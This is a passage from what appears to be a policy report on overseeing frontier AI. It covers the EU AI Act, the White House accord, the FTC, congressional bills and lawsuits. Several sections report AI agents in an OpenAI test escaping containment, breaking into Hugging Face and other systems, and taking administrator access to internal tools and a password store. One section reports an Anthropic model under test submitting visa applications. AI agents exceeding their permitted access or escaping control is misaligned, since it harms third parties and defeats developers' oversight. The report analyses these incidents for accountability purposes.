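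OpenAI could also invoke Article 2(6), which exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly because the Act treats product research differently from scientific research. To distinguish them, he borrows from EU chemicals law, which describes scientific research as small-scale work under controlled conditions. A model that researchers build to study deception would probably qualify, while one that helps a company train better products would not. He admits that scale is an imperfect test, since some pure science, such as the work at CERN's particle collider, is very large-scale.

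The prototype is hard to classify under this test. OpenAI used it in a cybersecurity evaluation, which could count as scientific, but the conditions were evidently not well controlled. The exemption also requires that research be the model's only purpose, and only OpenAI's records could show whether the prototype had any other.

If the Act does not cover the prototype, the Commission probably has no right to inspect it, because Article 92 applies only to general-purpose models that the Act covers. The AI Office could then examine the models OpenAI sells but not the prototype, which did most of the damage.

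Timing could cause another dispute. The known intrusions happened between January and July 2026, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The companies could argue that it cannot fine them for conduct from that period. The Commission might reply that poor risk management continued after 2 August, but it would need evidence. The EU's Court of Justice would probably make the final decision on both the timing and the research exemption, and that could take years.

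A formal case would also take up scarce staff time. The think tanks that wrote to EU leaders want the Commission to use all its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should also cover fundamental rights and risks to society. Both requests are reasonable, but an office of this size will struggle to meet them at once. The Commission could more easily win a case about Claude Mythos 5 or another model on sale, but only a case about the prototype would settle whether it can inspect models that companies never release.

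## United States federal oversight without a dedicated statute

The European Commission can order a developer to open its models to inspection, but no American agency has a similar power written for AI. The federal government relies instead on a voluntary accord with six companies, a small testing centre, consumer-protection law and its position as a customer.

According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the Trump administration spent its first year dismantling the Biden administration's AI safety work, beginning with Biden's executive order asking developers to carry out safety evaluations. By May 2026, it was seeking agreements with those developers. Sources said the companies were willing to cooperate, partly to avoid harsher measures.

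### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a one-page accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, one of the five frontier developers that Charnock and colleagues name, is not among the signatories. The accord's formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. As described by Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) and by Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, it asks each company for four things:

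- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and keep it from hacking into other systems
- internal staff with enough authority to oversee those controls
- an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work
- a board committee to review what the internal and external auditors report

The accord set no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

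| By | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for building technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal rules for those safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Aim to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping its promises |

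A company could meet all the December deadlines by naming a team, signing a contract and publishing a timetable, without anyone testing a model. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the companies have no deadline for finishing an audit or fully implementing the safeguards. The controls are supposed to cover models' behaviour in "critical areas", a term nobody has defined.

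The auditing deadline is also very short. Six companies have four weeks to hire auditors, and only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier developer. Anthropic and OpenAI already host outside evaluators, so they may have little left to do. A company starting from nothing could meet the deadline by hiring a firm that has never examined a frontier model.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and the administration's displeasure. That displeasure can hurt a company, as Anthropic has found, but it depends on the mood of the White House rather than on how serious the lapse was.

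### The task force

The Super Intelligence Force is responsible for overseeing the accord. On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. The vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Scott Kupor, and Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025.

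The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It is meant to settle how the government should handle the technology within 120 days of that date, by 12 February 2027. It has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

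Its most useful project may be a reporting system that Michael is to build, through which developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The system would cover far more than California's definition of a critical safety incident. It would clearly include the Hugging Face attack and the task force's first case, in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. A government would want to know about that case, even though hardly anyone would call it a catastrophe.

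The task force's leaders warned companies that late notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", but did not say what they would do about either. No federal rule requires developers to report, and those that report promptly expose themselves to investigation. The system will therefore depend on companies expecting the government to find out anyway.

### What CAISSI can and cannot do

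CAISSI, now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is responsible for the government's own testing. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, created the centre in its current form. It replaced the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute. No statute establishes the centre, so a commerce secretary can rename it, shrink it or change its work, and it cannot make a developer hand over a model.

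A draft House bill from June 2026 would have partly fixed this by establishing the centre in law and authorising $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. That is about ten times what the centre was due to receive in 2026.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final version allowed 30 days for the review, down from 90 in an earlier version. Thirty days would still be much longer than the four that Britain's AI Security Institute had for GPT-6.2 Astra. The order states that it creates no licensing, permitting or approval requirement, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. It also gave the testing centre no role,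 and a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to tell Axios' *AI+ Government* why.

That partly reflected the administration's priorities. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes the policy as focused on cybersecurity and national security, with less emphasis on broader AI safety. It was also a compromise. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* cites a Politico report of three camps inside the administration. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wanted to favour innovation. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Claude Mythos, in case foreign adversaries turned them into weapons. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted companies to voluntarily offer the government a first look, and the order largely followed their approach.

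Formally, a developer may release a model even if the government objects, but in practice developers seem to have less freedom. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise what the administration already does. The clearest evidence is that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, because of an export-control directive. A company that has seen this happen to a rival will think carefully before releasing a model over officials' objections, even if the review is voluntary.

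It is hard to know how often officials have delayed or changed a release, because the government publishes neither its criteria nor its decisions. This is a weakness even for people who want dangerous models stopped. An informal veto can stop a dangerous model quickly, but officials can also use it against a company they dislike or waive it for one they favour, and outsiders would have trouble telling which had happened.

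The centre's independence is also in doubt. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story based on unnamed sources, CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. There is an innocent explanation, since worrying test results ought to reach people who can act on them. But the White House also negotiates with the developers and has made American dominance in AI a political cause. If a test found a serious danger in a leading American model shortly before its release, the testers would be reporting it to people with several reasons to disregard it. Informal reporting also leaves fewer records for Congress or a court to examine later.

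### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to answer its questions. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR and began before OpenAI's unreleased model went rogue.

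In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News later reported that the agency had asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported the same month that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies.

The Federal Trade Commission's authority over AI developers comes from the FTC Act, which does not mention AI. Section 5 of the act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, with separate tests for unfairness and deception.

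Under Section 5, a practice is deceptive if a company makes a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, so good faith is no defence. In this respect, the federal ban is stricter than California's SB 53, whose good-faith exception would probably protect Anthropic's July account of its three incidents. But the FTC would have to show that the account mattered to customers, and few people read incident reports before choosing a chatbot. A false claim in a system card about how well a safeguard works would be easier to challenge, especially if businesses had relied on it.

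A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, if they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Running hacking tests without adequate containment might well qualify. But the test requires injury to consumers, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which was harmed as an outsider rather than as a customer. The FTC might therefore do better to argue that careless testing also put ordinary users' data at risk.

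Section 5 could also give the White House accord some of the force it lacks. If a company tells the public that it has an independent auditor when it does not, it has made a false claim about its business. The FTC has brought deception cases on this basis before, against companies that falsely said they belonged to Safe Harbor, a voluntary programme for protecting Europeans' data. A promise to "aim" for something is harder to break, so the wording of the December deadlines may matter more than it first appears.

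The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Instead, it usually negotiates an order, which often lasts 20 years and can require a security programme with regular outside assessments. It has sometimes gone further, as in 2021, when it required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete facial-recognition models that the company had built with users' photos. A company that breaks its order can face a penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook agreed to a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

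A Federal Trade Commission consent order could require an audit of OpenAI or Anthropic without any new law, but the Facebook case gives reason to doubt how much it would achieve. Facebook's 2012 order required outside assessments every two years, and in 2017 the accounting firm PwC concluded that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. That assessment covered much of the period in which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica held data taken from tens of millions of users.

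METR was included although it does not sell AI models to consumers. It has seen internal evidence at several developers, including material that Anthropic redacted from METR's public reports. If the FTC obtained that evidence, it could check conclusions that readers currently have to take on trust. But developers might share less with evaluators if they expect the government to collect the evidence later, and the legal costs will be harder for a small nonprofit to bear than for OpenAI.

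The FTC is not entirely separate from the White House either. Ferguson attended the December meeting that set the accord's deadlines, so OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating with an official from the agency that was investigating them. When asked how the government would deal with misuse, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noticed that he left out the FTC.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

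The government can also pressure developers as a buyer. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and by early 2026 the two were arguing over its terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a supply-chain risk. Such labels had mainly concerned suppliers with links to foreign adversaries. The designation threatened Anthropic's business beyond the contract, because it affected whether other defence contractors could use Claude in their Pentagon work.

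Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction. She found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public statements, in breach of the First Amendment. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case. As of April, neither court had made a final decision.

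In this case the government did the reverse of oversight when it used its buying power to try to make a developer remove limits on its own product, then tried to punish the company for keeping them. An agency could use the same power to promote safety by refusing to buy any model whose developer had not passed an independent audit, and it could write that condition into many of its contracts without a new statute. But the condition would apply only to companies that want the government's business, and a department that urgently wants a model would find it hard to enforce.

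The dispute also affects how developers think about regulation. A company that has been in court over one official's decision has good reason to want judges involved before another official can block its models, and Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would require this.

### The bills in Congress

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. The proposals have become much stronger since then. Hashim and colleagues identify three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on 16 October, is a fourth option.

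| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) | Anthropic |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Outside evaluators who certify themselves |
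| Who can block a model | Commerce secretary | Regulator, by withholding approval | Regulator | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Stronger state laws on frontier AI | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force | Overridden |

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists five sponsors from both parties. That version would have required developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports and to report incidents, much as California does. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. A 90-day violation could therefore cost $90 million, whereas SB 53 does not specify how to count a prolonged violation.

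The July bill also sensibly addressed a weakness in Illinois's audits, which measure a company largely against a framework that it wrote. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* explains that a licensed verifier would judge whether each very large developer's framework was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk if followed. A third-party auditor would separately certify that each large developer followed its framework. A company with a vague framework might pass the audit, but the verifier should reject the framework. The argument for this design is that verifiers can update their methods as the technology changes, whereas Congress rarely updates technical standards written into law. Much depends on the licences, because verifiers paid by the companies will have the same incentives as any other auditor.

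Trahan's revised version still has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR is stricter because it would require developers to get approval before releasing any advanced model. The company would have to show that the model was safe enough, and it could not release the model if the regulator delayed or did not respond. A model that the company never meant to release might not need approval unless the law also covered internal use.

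Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models against government standards before internal as well as external deployment. They would have tested OpenAI's prototype before staff could use it, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, so the law would also need rules on how companies run evaluations. The bill also includes civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors released an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a draft text on 2 December.

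SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could then seek compensation from OpenAI without first settling whether an AI agent's break-in counts as OpenAI's own act. A fine under FRONTIER, by contrast, would go to the government.

### Limits on AI that builds AI

SAFE AI goes furthest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. CAISSI could require companies to set and respect limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Anthropic's draft also has provisions on automated research and containment failures, which Hashim considers an improvement on FRONTIER.

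A limit on the growth of capabilities would be hard to enforce. METR and Anthropic disagreed over how to describe the speedup in Anthropic's research, even though they had the same internal data. A company facing a legal limit would have an incentive to pick the measure that showed the slowest growth. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check, but they would miss improvements that come from better methods. The rule on human oversight may be the most practical of the three, provided the law specifies what a person must review.

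Another problem is that most of SAFE AI's measures would start only 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic in October, 18 months would bring as much progress as three years at the earlier rate. Some delay is unavoidable, because CAISSI would have to write standards and hire people able to work inside the companies, and the EU's experience shows how slow that hiring can be. Congress could shorten the wait by starting incident reports and access for evaluators first, since neither needs a finished safety standard.

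### How hard it should be to block a model

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government stop a model only by persuading a federal court. The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who objects that the court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available.

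The draft is also weak because evaluators would need no licence, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits. The draft would also never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

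Anthropic is right that somebody should be able to review an order to withdraw a product. Its recent experience shows that an official can act against a company for reasons that have little to do with safety. But the model may do harm, or its weights may be stolen, before a court case ends. A better rule would let the secretary act first, for a short period, and then require a judge to confirm or lift the order after weighing the harm of an unjustified order against the harm of delay. The July version of FRONTIER already allowed emergency orders that reached a developer's internal use, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

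### What happens to state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all, which is called preemption. Preemption is a large part of the debate over regulating frontier AI because only states have laws specifically about frontier AI.

Developers and some legislators would prefer one set of rules to fifty, and the first federal proposals offered that in exchange for new federal duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan. Their July bill would have stopped states from passing new laws on developers' transparency, third-party audits and incident reports. Anthropic's draft would override California's, New York's and Illinois's laws on frontier AI, and would prevent state legislatures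 and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Overriding Illinois's law could end its annual audits before the first one takes place.

By December none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws. Jacobs calls SAFE AI "a floor – not a ceiling". The argument for a single national rule has also weakened, because the three states copied much of each other's wording, but it would strengthen if their definitions or deadlines diverged.

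The administration has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" laws and refer them to a Justice Department litigation task force. The department was also to write rules that could cut off some broadband funding to states with such laws. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard that would override state laws. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found in April that the government was behind schedule. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs either a court victory or an agency with the legal power to make an overriding rule.

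### Self-policing or binding rules

Trump's case for letting companies police themselves is partly practical. He told reporters that frontier models are very complex and hard for outsiders to examine. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, added that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier congressional task force. A statute that names a test or a computing threshold may be out of date before it takes effect. The accord produced commitments with specific dates within ten weeks, while the EU took more than five years to go from proposal to enforcement. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety.

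Its defenders can also call it a first step. According to the text, it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law over time, and Mark Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei both described it as a start. Sacks was more satisfied. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

Outsiders who have examined frontier developers found flaws in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring within three weeks, which weakens the practical argument against outside examination. Few outsiders can do this work, and the models' complexity is a reason to pay for more examiners.

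Self-policing also depends on managers listening to their own staff. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before the Hugging Face attack. According to Duball's summary, company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. OpenAI's managers were not necessarily worse than those at other companies, since any company that slows down for safety is at a disadvantage if its rivals carry on. A rule that binds all of them reduces that disadvantage much more than a voluntary accord does.

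In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for enforceable standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and the preservation of states' powers. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the signatories argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies allow.

Both sides accuse the companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to obtain rules that would burden smaller competitors. Critics of the accord worry instead that the companies are securing rules too weak to burden anyone. Politico called the shorter review period in the June order the industry's "latest victory". The White House has since agreed to communicate with the signatories through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers'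 association. This is convenient, but it gives the largest companies a common voice that critics and smaller firms do not have.

Neither accusation proves that a particular rule is bad, because companies that know the technology will always help write the rules for it, and their proposals are sometimes good. A more useful test is whether officials could tighten the rule later without the companies' consent. The accord and Anthropic's draft fail this test. FRONTIER's licences pass it, and SAFE AI's government-set standards pass it most clearly, although officials could also loosen those standards.

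The strongest case is for making reports and audits compulsory first. Neither requires Congress to decide how safe a model must be, and both would produce evidence to help it decide that later. They would also add little to what the six signatories say they already intend to do.

None of this is likely to become law soon. Trump still opposes federal legislation, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse. Democrats will then control Congress, according to Hashim and colleagues, but the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills.

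## Lawsuits and liability

Courts can act against an AI developer without waiting for Congress to pass new laws. People a developer has harmed can sue under existing general laws on negligence, defective products, fraud or copyright. A judge can order the company to pay them, hand over records or change what it does. By December 2026, the plaintiffs suing OpenAI included ten state attorneys general, a Canadian province, several nonprofits and the families of people who had died after using ChatGPT.

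### How a lawsuit works

A plaintiff first needs standing, which usually means having suffered an injury of their own. To win an ordinary negligence case, they must then prove that:

1. the company had a duty to take reasonable care towards them
2. it breached that duty
3. the breach caused them harm
4. the harm is of a kind that the law compensates

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, it would have little trouble establishing standing, and OpenAI has admitted that its agents carried out the attack. To prove a breach, Hugging Face would have to show that a careful company would have contained its agents better. Proving that OpenAI owed it a duty of care could be harder, because American courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses. In 2019, for example, California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak could not recover lost income from the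 gas company because they had suffered no injury or property damage. Hugging Face could reply that taking over a server counts as property damage.

The company usually begins by asking the judge to dismiss the case. The judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and considers only whether the law would then offer a remedy. If the judge refuses to dismiss the case, it moves to discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath. Most cases then settle. In the rest, the court decides who wins and may award damages or issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. A plaintiff who cannot wait that long can ask for a preliminary injunction, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon.

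### What discovery can reveal

Through discovery, plaintiffs can get the emails, chat messages and drafts that a company's employees wrote for each other, while disclosure laws mostly give outsiders documents that the company wrote for them. OpenAI can keep an engineer's remark about a skipped test out of Apollo Research's report by refusing to confirm it, but a plaintiff's lawyer can ask the engineer about it under oath.

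Lawsuits have already uncovered a good deal of information about AI developers. In Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified in 2025 about a 52-page memo that accused Sam Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. In The New York Times' copyright case, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. The disclosure laws would not have required OpenAI to reveal the memo or hand over the conversations.

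Discovery could also clarify how OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has said that its own security alert on 19 July led staff to the agents' activity. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, OpenAI claims that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Both accounts could be true if staff saw the alert but did not understand it. The alert's timestamp and the messages staff sent that day would help show what happened.

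California had already subpoenaed OpenAI's records. The state alleges that it received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Now that the dispute is in court, a judge can rule on what OpenAI must produce.

The public may see little of the evidence that a company hands over in discovery. Judges often let companies keep sensitive documents confidential, and a settlement can end a case before anyone discusses the evidence in open court. Discovery can also be hard on plaintiffs. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, for a list of the people who attended his memorial.

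### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

On 29 September 2026 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack. Duball calls the suit a class action, a case that one plaintiff brings on behalf of many. But *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes one organisation suing on its own behalf, and LASST is not asking for damages.

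LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to. OpenAI might reply that its AI agents broke in without any instruction from its staff. A state law in force since January 2026 partly blocks that defence by barring developers from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. But LASST still has to prove knowledge. It alleges that employees or officers either knew or were wilfully blind, meaning they deliberately avoided finding out.

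LASST's best evidence is the timing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May and seized administrator control of an internal software tool on 26 June. OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. The recorded attack on Hugging Face began two days later.

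Restarting the tests so soon looks careless, but it is less clear that anyone knew the agents would enter other companies' systems, since OpenAI's leaders had not yet understood the extent of the problem. If the court finds only carelessness, LASST's computer-crime claim will probably fail.

LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, so it must also show that it lost money or property. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack. This may be enough, because in 2023 California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna under the same law, on evidence that the association's staff had spent at least 200 hours responding to one of Aetna's policies. But OpenAI could object that briefing people about AI incidents is LASST's ordinary work.

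The injunction LASST wants would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, including through its agents. Such access is already illegal, but breaking an injunction is contempt of court, which a judge can punish without a new lawsuit. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". No ruling had appeared publicly by early December.

Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, has not taken OpenAI to court. It asked OpenAI for $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, but LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said in September that Hugging Face was not taking legal action, for "structural reasons". Hugging Face hosts models that OpenAI publishes, so it may have commercial reasons to avoid a lawsuit.

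Schneier asks why the government has not charged OpenAI under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and how the attack differs from the Morris worm, an experimental program that disabled thousands of computers in 1988. One difference is that OpenAI meant its agents to stay in a practice environment, while Robert Morris, the student who released the worm, meant it to enter other people's machines. Morris did not mean to cause damage, but an appeals court ruled in 1991 that his intent to enter the machines was enough.

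No court has decided how to establish intent under US computer-intrusion law when an AI program causes the intrusion, according to law firms cited in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. On 5 August an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed with a claim under that law against Perplexity, whose AI agents had covertly accessed Amazon customers' accounts. But those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling may not settle cases where an AI program acts on its own. Britain may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the question of whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real-world cyber harm should be an offence there.

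### State attorneys general

An attorney general can sue on the public's behalf and usually demand documents before filing a case. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. State officials had decided in August that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable under SB 53, but Bonta's claims rest on older and broader laws. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate containment, and that it misled people about how carefully it ran those tests.

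The investigation has already led OpenAI to disclose to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other cases in the complaint, including intrusions at the software library RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation. In another case, agents got administrator access to the OpenAI system that stores the company's passwords and keys. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer faces. That may be a fair objection to Bonta's choice of defendant, but it does little to answer the allegations.

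California wants an injunction, the repayment of profits and up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 of them would cost OpenAI at most $200,000. If it counted misleading statements instead, the total could be much larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 communications.

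The nuisance claim is less predictable. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean water. Paint makers agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to settle a nuisance case over lead paint in California homes. But Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021 because it thought the trial court had extended nuisance law too far.

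Other states have concentrated on ChatGPT. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten counts, including negligence and strict liability, against OpenAI companies and Altman personally. Eight more states sued separately on 14 October. The eight states' main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also cite the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa added a count over the testing of autonomous agents. Nine state courts therefore have similar claims before them and could reach different answers.

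Some plaintiffs want courts to stop AI development. In September Florida asked a court to halt OpenAI's work on new models, as Walker and Lotz (2026) report in *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*. On 12 November four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to freeze the most advanced work at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they want the court to treat recursive self-improvement and other practices as unlawful. A judge may well be reluctant to decide an industry's future through a consumer-protection case, and would find it easier to order better containment or an independent audit.

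### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

Delaware and California obtained their strongest controls over OpenAI without a trial. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit. To turn its business into a for-profit public benefit corporation, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. The two met OpenAI's lawyers and sent the company a joint letter about harm to children, according to the Washington Examiner's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*.

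In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose the restructuring, on several conditions:

- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not its shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release.
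- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

Unlike a voluntary safety framework, these conditions bind OpenAI, and neither state had to pass a law to get them. They did not prevent the Hugging Face attack nine months later. The committee's clearest power is over releases, and the attack came largely from a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The committee also oversees the company's safety processes more generally, so it could have asked about the tests, but only if someone had told it there was a problem. The method has limited reach, since it worked only because OpenAI was a charity that needed the states' consent.

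### Deaths linked to chatbots

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI app after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway declined to treat that output as protected speech at that early stage of the case. She let most of the claims proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product, to the extent that they concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

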